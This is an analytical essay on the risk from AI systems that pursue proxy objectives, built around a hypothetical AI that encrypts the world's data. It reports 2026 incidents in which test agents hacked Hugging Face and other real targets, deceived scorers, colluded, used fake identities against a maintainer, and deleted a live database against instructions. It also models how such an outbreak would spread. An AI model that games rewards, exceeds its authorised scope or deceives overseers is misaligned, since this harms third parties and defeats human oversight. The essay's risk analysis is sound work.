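Such a floor is more reasonable than it looks. A million one-megabyte records fill a terabyte, and the chance that a program filling the disk at random would reproduce them is about the same as the chance of a coin landing heads 8 trillion times in a row. Safe outcomes are that rare if the alternative to them is an arbitrary arrangement of the data.

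But finding a safe outcome can take far less information than describing one in full. The prohibitive figure depends on treating nearly every detail as if it mattered, when most details in years of computer logs could change without leaving anybody worse off. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, fewer than seven bits would be enough to identify a safe one, even if a full description of it took up terabytes.

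Theorem 1 gives no reason for alarm when the limit is small, but safe objectives could still be hard to write, because they may need far more information than that limit.

### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, an agent that learns it is terrible for one hospital to lose its records learns nothing about how bad the same loss would be at another hospital. Real preferences have far more structure, and a short rule such as "leave people's records readable" covers an enormous number of outcomes.

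Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. They argue that the limit can stay just as high, because a whole group may be no easier to attain than any one of its members. This holds if events are fully predictable and either all or none of the outcomes in a group are attainable, which they assume for this argument.

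That is hard to accept for large groups. One such group is all outcomes in which owners can read their records. One exact sequence of log entries may be impossible to produce, but the system can nearly always stay in the group by doing nothing. The group's attainability is then close to 1, and with the same threshold and floor, the limit falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3 bits.

The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes are attainable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this, although it is making a different point. It notes that what would happen without an AI usually carries information about human preferences, because people have shaped the world to suit themselves, continue to do so, and evolved to need what the Earth provides, such as oxygen. Working hospitals, for example,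 are attainable largely because people wanted hospitals and built them. An objective that refers to the present state of the world can therefore draw on much information that nobody has to write down, and some penalties for side effects rely on this.

None of this makes an objective safer if it doesn't refer to the present state of the world. "Minimise the records that outsiders can read" doesn't, and it still ranks destroying the keys first. The theorem's assumptions are too strong to show that nearly every fixed objective is dangerous, but a careless objective can be dangerous even if those assumptions don't hold.

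### Whether a narrow system is capable enough

The results apply to "sufficiently capable" agents. In Theorem 1, such an agent knows exactly how the world responds to its actions and always finds the best behaviour for its proxy, which no real system does. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with the right limits on its capability can be useful even with a poor proxy.

A narrow system is further from this ideal than a general agent, because it has no representation of hospitals and cannot predict what happens when one loses its records. This ignorance also prevents some failures, which leaves designers fewer to anticipate. For example, a program that only finds flaws and encrypts files will not try to rewrite the simulator its makers use to test it. How much this helps depends on the domain. A chess program can do little beyond playing chess, but a computer security program can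 affect hospitals, banks and power stations.

The theorem does not straightforwardly apply to general agents either. Developers often stop training before a model has fully optimised its reward, then release it with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective once it is in use. They leave open whether it behaves as though it were.

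A system far short of an ideal agent could produce the encryption scenario. It only has to find one option that scores better than the acceptable ones and be able to carry it out. In the million-record example, a short script could choose that option, but carrying it out on other people's computers would be difficult.

### Whether so crude a system could succeed

Many people find this scenario contradictory because a machine able to break into nearly every computer on Earth should also be able to infer that hospitals want to read their own records.

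Loosemore argues along these lines about superintelligent machines. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's objection that the story of the smiling faces makes the AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He adds that an intelligent system would know that its knowledge is incomplete and that its reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers told it that a plan resulted from a design mistake, it would have to take that possibility seriously. In his view, the disaster happens only if the machine disregards the warning.

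He thinks people accept this reply because they picture AI as a rigid logic engine that never doubts its conclusions. By his count in 2014, there were no generally intelligent machines of that type, but there were about seven billion people, whose minds weigh many loose constraints at once and take account of context.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum reply to Loosemore, accepts that the machine doesn't care but denies that this involves any confusion. The AI that Yudkowsky has in mind understands the protest and correctly concludes that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake, but this doesn't change its behaviour because nobody programmed it to do what its programmers want. This seems logically right. A chess program that could also explain how much its opponent would like to win would still play for checkmate.

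*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes this reply's separation of intelligence from goals. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that an agent of any intelligence could pursue any goal, an idea known as the orthogonality thesis. The paper argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it. That is plausible for animals, but a program that finds flaws in software didn't evolve as they did, and its designers choose what it is rewarded for.

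The philosophers Müller and Cannon distinguish general intelligence from instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. They object that the standard argument for existential risk from AI relies on one kind in one premise and the other in the next. Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument.

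The encryption scenario requires instrumental skill in only one domain. A system that understands software can find a flaw in a hospital's software without understanding medicine or knowing what the hospital uses the software for.

Still, the objection is partly right that such a system would be limited, because knowing what an unfamiliar machine is for often helps predict how it behaves. A system that can do a wider range of things is more likely to be a general agent, which could say what the instruction meant.

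A general agent can understand what a request is meant to achieve, so the risk depends on whether it acts on that understanding. Developers train their models to follow the intended meaning of a request, and in everyday use the models mostly do. An agent told to protect a company's data will not normally destroy the keys. A catastrophe of this kind would require an exception, which researchers can look for by giving agents a task and watching what they do.

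## What AI agents have done in single-minded pursuit of a task

Between April and July 2026, general-purpose agents in three sets of cybersecurity tests acted against real companies or people whom nobody had asked them to target. In 2025, a coding agent in everyday use had erased a customer's live database. In each case the agent had a limited job, and the harm came from how it went about that job. Investigators inferred the agents' motives mostly from their reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts.

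### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw, and no other, to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, and each was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

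Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow what the test required. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, which was itself a breach, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

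By then the agents no longer needed stolen answers, because within hours of making contact they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past it, and the attack grew out of that effort.

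Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. According to a later company account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym.

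Hugging Face detected the attack itself, cut off the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and then shut down the research model. These steps restored control of the systems but could not undo the copying of private data.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

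| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned understanding the scorer to about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records to about 30%. OpenAI's report instead describes the motive as cheating by looking for solutions online. The two accounts overlap, because an agent might read a record of someone else's attempt either to copy the answer or to see how the scorer had marked it. METR's account fits the order of events better, since the agents could already produce the flags and many were confident that their task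 had no legitimate solution.

The percentages are rough. The investigators had no time to check the sorting in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

The difference matters for prevention. A developer who thinks agents are stealing answers will hide the answers better, but that would not have affected agents that already had them. Removing the impossible tasks, or telling the agents how the scorer worked, would have addressed the motive METR describes.

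On either account, the agents did not set out to hurt Hugging Face. An employee who helped analyse the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent obtained a key that could delete or restart the company's servers. It refrained from doing so on ethical grounds but kept using other stolen credentials.

The agents understood that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," and the investigators found many similar remarks. They also describe one agent that refused to take part after recognising the activity as malicious. They searched about 1,300 records and found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

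"Single-minded" also doesn't quite describe these agents, because more than their own tasks guided them. Agents that were running out of time volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help others. A system pursuing only its own score would not do that. OpenAI thinks this happened because it had trained models to work in teams, and that training carried over to agents that were supposed to be working separately.

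### How training encouraged it

OpenAI's account of the origins of this behavior closely matches the problem of proxy objectives. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received the reward, because the score depended only on how well the result matched. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model.

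Some of the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. In May 2026 an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open, and it tried to break into an internal OpenAI service to get internet access. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a site that offered no way to set it, so it took full control of the machine it was working on and changed the time there. OpenAI says training rewarded behaviour like this.

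These two small cases may be more relevant to the encryption story than the attack itself. An agent in a hacking test already has permission to break into something, so it only has to misjudge the target to go wrong. The agent with the spreadsheet was doing office work, and it still tried to break in when it couldn't proceed the proper way.

No outsider has confirmed this explanation, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions an independent inquiry would still have to settle, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address its causes. METR expects that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

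### Exercises that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six runs. Each model had to find a flag hidden in a fictional network. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests had left the internet accessible.

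| Model | What it did | Damage | What it concluded about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data | The company was real, but the attack continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 systems and took credentials from a security company | The internet might be real, then that it was not |
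| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to that application | The company was real, so it stopped |

Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models had a goal of its own. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computer's date was in 2026, which it took as proof that the scenario was staged.

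The package stayed online for about an hour before the public registry's security systems removed it. The models had entered the systems of three companies. Two of them had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was working with them on repairs when it published its account. It had not yet managed to reach the third.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in the last week of July. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge involving GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the person who maintained it.

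Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. The agents seem to have acted only to solve the challenge, but AISI called the Mythos sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

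In AISI's tests, about one run in 12 went out of bounds. Anthropic's figure is about one in 23,500. The two are not directly comparable because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Neither figure is much help in estimating how often an agent would do this in an ordinary office.

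### A deleted database

The case whose effect most resembles the encryption story happened outside a test. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit and posting his progress publicly. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and a similar number of companies.

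It is unclear why the agent deleted the database. The agent wrote that it had panicked when the database appeared to be empty, but a model's later account of its behaviour is poor evidence of what caused it. The agent also wrote that Lemkin could not get the data back, but he tried anyway and restored it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

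This agent destroyed data without having to bypass any defences, because it already had access. The records survived because the platform kept earlier versions that the agent had not deleted.

### A failure of the AI or of security

The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives one reading of the largest case, in which the agents did what intruders do and the company failed to watch them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked an internal service offline. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on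 the internet the next day.

Anthropic similarly considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and settings in which a model runs. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident database, also attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments.

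A competing interpretation is that these were early, small versions of the failure that AI safety researchers have long feared. Poor security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face but not why they tried. OpenAI partly accepts this interpretation. In its technical report, it calls the episode "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

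If everything had been configured correctly, with no internet access, all six of Anthropic's runs would have been harmless exercises. This supports Anthropic's verdict over other readings, although Anthropic has an interest in that verdict. It fits Opus 4.7 least well, because that model recognised that a company was real and kept going.

Better containment at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have tried to deceive the scorer because their training had rewarded cheating. The containment failed partly because of flaws nobody had known about, so correct settings alone might not have contained the agents. Misalignment is a stronger explanation in this case. Monitoring could have ended the episode in June, but OpenAI would still have had a model that behaved the same way the next time.

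A fair objection is that the companies had turned off protections that customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps. If those results hold, the danger is mainly inside the laboratories, where developers run their newest models with the fewest restrictions.

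Much of the evidence about Hugging Face comes from OpenAI or passed through it. The company chose the period that the outside investigators could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. The investigators say they noted any omission that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a forum version of the report, objects to the restrictive terms and argues that the law should require companies to submit to such investigations after serious incidents.

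### How close the cases come to the encryption story

The version of the encryption story with a general agent assumes that the agent understands its instructions and goes past them anyway. There were hundreds of examples of this in the Hugging Face attack. Most of these agents saw the mistake and carried on, which counters the objection that a capable system would see it and stop.

These cases are not evidence about narrow systems, because the agents read a research paper, divided up work, argued about ethics and wrote misleading descriptions of their own code. A specialised program for finding flaws could do none of those things, and the cases don't show what it could accomplish without them.

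The agents were also more strategic than the encrypting system. Two thirds of those in METR's sample sought infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any purpose. In at least 96 of the records, an agent disguised some of its actions. These disguises were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wished to hide from people. Still, the encrypting system has no reason to deceive anyone, so in this respect the attack is closer to the early stages of a takeover story than to a plain accident.

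The greatest difference from the encryption story is in the damage. In that story, the system's score improves when the data becomes unreadable. The agents at Hugging Face took information, and their objective gave them no reason to destroy it. One downloaded a private archive of test material, encrypted the copy and stored it in a public place. Of the agents described here, only Replit's destroyed live data. It erased one customer's records, and he got them back.

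## How far the damage could spread before it is stopped

Replit's agent damaged one customer's database. In the encryption story, the damage reaches most of the world's connected computers, but people would try to stop it before it spread that far. How far it gets depends on how many machines the system can reach, how fast it moves between them and how long people take to react.

### A model of spread

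Researchers who study computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, often describe an outbreak with the logistic model:

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βt))

I(t) is the number of machines the program has captured by time t, starting from a single machine at time zero. N is the total number of machines it can reach. β is the growth rate, the number of new machines that each captured machine adds per unit of time while nearly all the others are still free. e is the constant equal to about 2.718. Early in an outbreak, the number of captured machines doubles every 0.693/β units of time.

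Growth is almost exponential at first because each captured machine helps to capture others. It slows as uncaptured machines become harder to find, and it stops when all N machines have been captured.

Suppose the encrypting system can reach a million machines, and the number it has locked doubles every hour. The damage then depends on how soon somebody stops it.

| Time until someone stops it | Machines locked | Share of the million |
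|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,100 | 0.4% |
| 16 hours | 61,500 | 6% |
| 20 hours | 512,000 | 51% |
| 24 hours | 944,000 | 94% |

After half a day, the outbreak still looks like a temporary problem for a few companies. Most of the damage occurs in the eight hours between the second and last rows.

Reaction time therefore matters more than anything except the growth rate. Halving the number of reachable machines roughly halves the loss after 24 hours, but halving the reaction time from 24 hours to 12 divides the loss by about 230. The growth rate (β) matters as much as the reaction time (t) because the formula contains them only as a product. If the number of locked machines doubled every two hours instead of every hour, the system would have locked 0.4% of the machines after a full day. Whether a 12-hour response is fast enough depends on how many doublings happen in that time.

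The model assumes that captured machines keep spreading the program, which may not hold here. A system that encrypts the files a computer needs to run can no longer use that computer to spread. A general agent may also do all its work from its owner's data centre, so locking more machines would not speed it up. The number of locked machines would then grow at a constant rate, which is not necessarily slower. At 1,000 machines a minute, the agent would lock 720,000 in 12 hours.

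### The test case of Slammer

On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began spreading among computers running a Microsoft database product. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak from traffic reaching networks they monitored. They estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. They counted 74,856 infected addresses and treated this as a lower bound, so 75,000 is a reasonable value for N.

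With those two inputs, the logistic model predicts that Slammer would infect 90% of the machines in about 165 seconds, or between 145 and 184 seconds given the uncertainty in the doubling time. According to the published finding, Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, which is more than three times the predicted time.

Part of the gap comes from the measurement. The monitors detected an infected machine only when it happened to send traffic their way, so nobody knows exactly when each infection happened, and 10 minutes is an upper limit. But the worm also slowed down, because its copies sent so much traffic that they clogged the networks they needed. In the early phase, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. At the peak, about three minutes in, all the copies together tried 55 million a second, which is only about 730 each if 75,000 were running.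 According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, the worm's spread matched the simple model for roughly the first 40 seconds.

The model therefore describes the start of an outbreak better than its end, and it overstates the speed of any program that uses up something it depends on. An encrypting system, for example, could be limited by computing power or by the time it takes to rewrite a full disk.

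Many sites blocked the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could, so the blocking only relieved congestion. Moore, Paxson and colleagues' *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) concludes that only automatic defences can limit a worm this fast. Slammer was unusually easy to block, because its traffic was recognisable and used a channel that few important services needed. If it had used a channel that everyone needs, such as the one for web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

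The earlier worm Code Red spread more slowly. In July 2001 it infected over 359,000 machines in a day, with the number doubling about every 37 minutes. Using those figures, the model gives about 13 hours to reach 90% of the machines, which is long enough for people to meet, decide and act.

The Slammer worm contained no code meant to destroy anything, but it led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, and it knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Most of this harm was a by-product of the traffic it generated. A system that encrypted files and spread as quickly could disrupt networks before anyone noticed a locked file.

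### How WannaCry stopped

The logistic model has no term for luck, which largely stopped one of the best-known outbreaks. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry encrypted files on computers in many countries, including some in British hospitals, and demanded payment to unlock them. On each new machine it first tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it continued only if it got no response. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the address to study the worm. The address then began to respond, and most copies stopped spreading, though Hutchins did not realise at first that he had caused this.

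According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 caused more than 14 billion dollars in damage, even though neither could adapt to what it encountered.

Defenders can't count on a worm having a flaw like that, but there is some reason to expect such features more often in an accident than in an attack. A company's engineers routinely make their software check for updates, confirm its licence or report back to a central server, and they have no motive to remove these links. The engineers in the encryption story would also tell defenders everything they knew, whereas WannaCry's creators did not tell them about the address. This helps only if the system still uses those links when running on other people's machines.

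### What keeps machines out of reach

N, the number of machines a worm can infect, is usually far smaller than the number of computers in the world. The Slammer worm could infect only machines that ran Microsoft's database software and lacked a patch Microsoft had released about six months earlier.

Differences in software also slow a worm down. Slammer tried random addresses from a pool of about 4.3 billion, and roughly one in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. At 4,000 tries a second, each copy found a vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds, which is roughly consistent with the measured doubling time. With half as many vulnerable machines, each search would have taken twice as long, and so would each doubling of infections. Software variety therefore lowers both N and β. Even so, Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000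 machines in under an hour.

Separating networks limits how far the damage can spread. If the million machines in the example sat in 100 sealed networks of 10,000, a system that started in one of them could never lock more than 1% of the total, however slowly people reacted. Few real networks are sealed this well, because organisations share suppliers. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes an attack on customers of one cloud backup service that gave the intruders access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) reports a separate attack in November 2026, in which hackers used a flaw in one website tool to insert malicious code into sites associated with at least 178 organisations.

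An outbreak cannot reach a computer while it is switched off or disconnected. A laptop in a drawer survives the first night, but its owner may lose it later by turning it on to see what has happened.

### What an adaptive system changes

Slammer could not infect machines that ran different software. A system that can study an unfamiliar machine and find another way in can infect some of these too, which increases N. The narrow AI virus that Turchin and Denkenberger describe has this ability. They think a virus becomes a global risk if the hardware it affects is spread around the world, or if a small amount of hardware can do worldwide harm, as with the control systems of nuclear weapons. Their worst case starts with a deliberately built weapon, and either one virus can affect almost all computers or many viruses strike at nearly the same time.

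They expect that if such viruses appear gradually, antivirus companies could prepare for them, and people could turn off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough would remove that chance.

*Military AI Cyber Agents* focuses more on what happens after the spread. It describes AI weapons that plan and carry out their own operations. Besides copying itself, such a weapon could run in parts on different machines, with spare copies of each part, so that the surviving parts could repair the losses.

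The paper answers two objections to this scenario. The first is that AI systems are too brittle to work without supervision because they fail in unexpected situations. The paper replies that computer networks are much easier to interpret than a battlefield because machines exchange data in well-defined formats. The second objection is that large AI models would be detected because of the traffic they create when they copy themselves. In response, the paper cites thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that the victims did not detect in time.

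The first reply is reasonable, but reading traffic correctly is only part of the work, and the paper acknowledges that brittleness remains a problem. The second shows that defenders miss large transfers, but it doesn't show that they would miss thousands of them during an emergency. The paper also acknowledges that a model split across distant machines would be slow and hard to coordinate, and estimates that engineers will need a few years to overcome this. Even then, someone would have to build the self-repairing network, or the system would have to work out that it needed one. The encrypting system has no strategy, so it might have no spare copies and no reason to make them.

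Adaptation also takes time. The Slammer worm needed only a single packet of data to infect a machine because it did the same thing everywhere. A system that investigates each target has to collect information, try an approach and learn from failure, so its reach is wider but each step is slower. A system that solves a problem slowly once and then applies the solution everywhere at the speed of a worm would be more worrying than either.

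At the other extreme, the World Economic Forum's AI weeds would fill memory and network capacity gradually. Defenders would have years to respond, but they may not notice the problem. Encryption is harder to overlook because owners discover it as soon as they try to open a file.

### What AI systems could do in 2026

The best public measurements of how well AI can break into networks come from AISI, the British institute whose test agents went out of bounds in July. AISI builds simulated company networks, called "cyber ranges", and counts how often a model completes an entire attack without help.

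| Date of report | Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
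| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Both this range and Cooling Tower represent small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also tracks shorter tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February, AISI estimated that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

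Zero Energy was meant to be much harder, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes on its fastest run.

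The test made several things easier than they would be in practice. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.
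- The network was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services, as most companies do.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. In a passage quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models behaved in ways it had not seen before and could probably do more.

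For the encryption story, the time and cost of each success matter as much as the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that pace, 1,000 copies working around the clock would get through about 1,560 such networks a day, at a cost of roughly $260,000. Getting through a million in a day would take about 640,000 copies and $168 million. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so 640,000 copies would be at least ten times as many as in that test.

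That calculation could be far too reassuring. Many real networks are easier to break into than Zero Energy, and a system that has found a flaw in common software does not have to find it again for each victim. Costs are also falling. The median run of GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two successful models, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. On the other hand, the test only required obtaining one administrator's credentials, and locking every machine on a network would take more work.

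Attacks by criminals and spies provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source platform that connects language models to hacking tools. The Vanguard USA reports that some intrusions with ARTEX went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that the security company CrowdStrike attributed breaches of about 140 targets in 11 days to one Chinese group. That is about 13 a day, with people choosing the targets, and nothing in the figures suggests the exponential growth of a worm. Several large American services failed the week of the FBI's warning, but Stanton found no evidence linking the failures to ARTEX.

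These tests used only general models, so the results show what a general agent on a narrow task could reach but leave open how a specialised program would do. In July, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which no developer can switch off, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

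### Whether defenders speed up too

The skills used to break into a network can also be used to find and fix its weaknesses first. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, though it gives no figures. Defenders have some advantages, since they can examine their own systems openly, with full access and as much time as they like, and one repair protects everyone who installs it.

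The main weakness is the delay in installing patches. Slammer's victims were exposed for six months after a patch was available, so finding the flaw sooner would not have helped them. If AI helps defenders find twice as many flaws but organisations install patches no faster, more known flaws will remain unpatched. Haigh therefore mainly advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, to be able to isolate compromised systems, and to take old equipment offline if they cannot patch or monitor it. The FBI has started a 90-day campaign with a similar purpose, which Otto (2026), in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*, describes as a response to how quickly attackers now take control of networks.

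Nobody has yet published a good measurement of how attackers perform against active defenders. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, so a 12 out of 12 result measures only how the attacker performs unopposed. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its tests.

Suppose that, in the logistic model, AI makes the spread twice as fast, so that the number of locked machines doubles every half hour, and also makes the defenders twice as fast, so that they stop it after 6 hours instead of 12. The two changes cancel out, and the system still locks 0.4% of the million machines. But if 4 of the original 12 hours were spent waiting for managers to approve a shutdown, and AI cannot shorten that wait, the defenders need 8 hours. That is enough time for 16 doublings, and the loss rises to 6%. An organisation can remove the delay by letting software disconnect its networks without approval, but an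 occasional false alarm would then cut off a hospital unnecessarily.

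## Whether the encrypted data could be recovered

Stopping the system prevents further damage, but the data it has already encrypted stays locked. To recover it, the owners need a key, a flaw in the encryption, or a copy that the system never reached.

### How one key can lock everything

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. It is fast enough to encrypt whole disks. The usual method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), whose shortest keys are 128 bits (16 bytes) long.

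Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. The public key can only lock data, so its owner can share it freely, and only the private key can unlock that data. RSA, one of the most widely used forms, depends on a multiplication that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. Farkas (2026) explains in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* that the common 2,048-bit version multiplies two large prime numbers to produce a number up to 617 digits long. That number is part of the public key, and anyone who could find the two primes could work out the private key.

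Public-key encryption is too slow for large files, so software usually combines it with symmetric encryption. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 scans. The software encrypts each scan with its own 16-byte symmetric key, encrypts that key with the hospital's public key, and stores the encrypted key next to the scan. To open a scan, the hospital uses its private key to decrypt the symmetric key, then uses the symmetric key to decrypt the scan. If the hospital loses every copy of the private key, which takes up about two kilobytes, it can no longer open any of the 50,000 scans, even though the encrypted files are intact.

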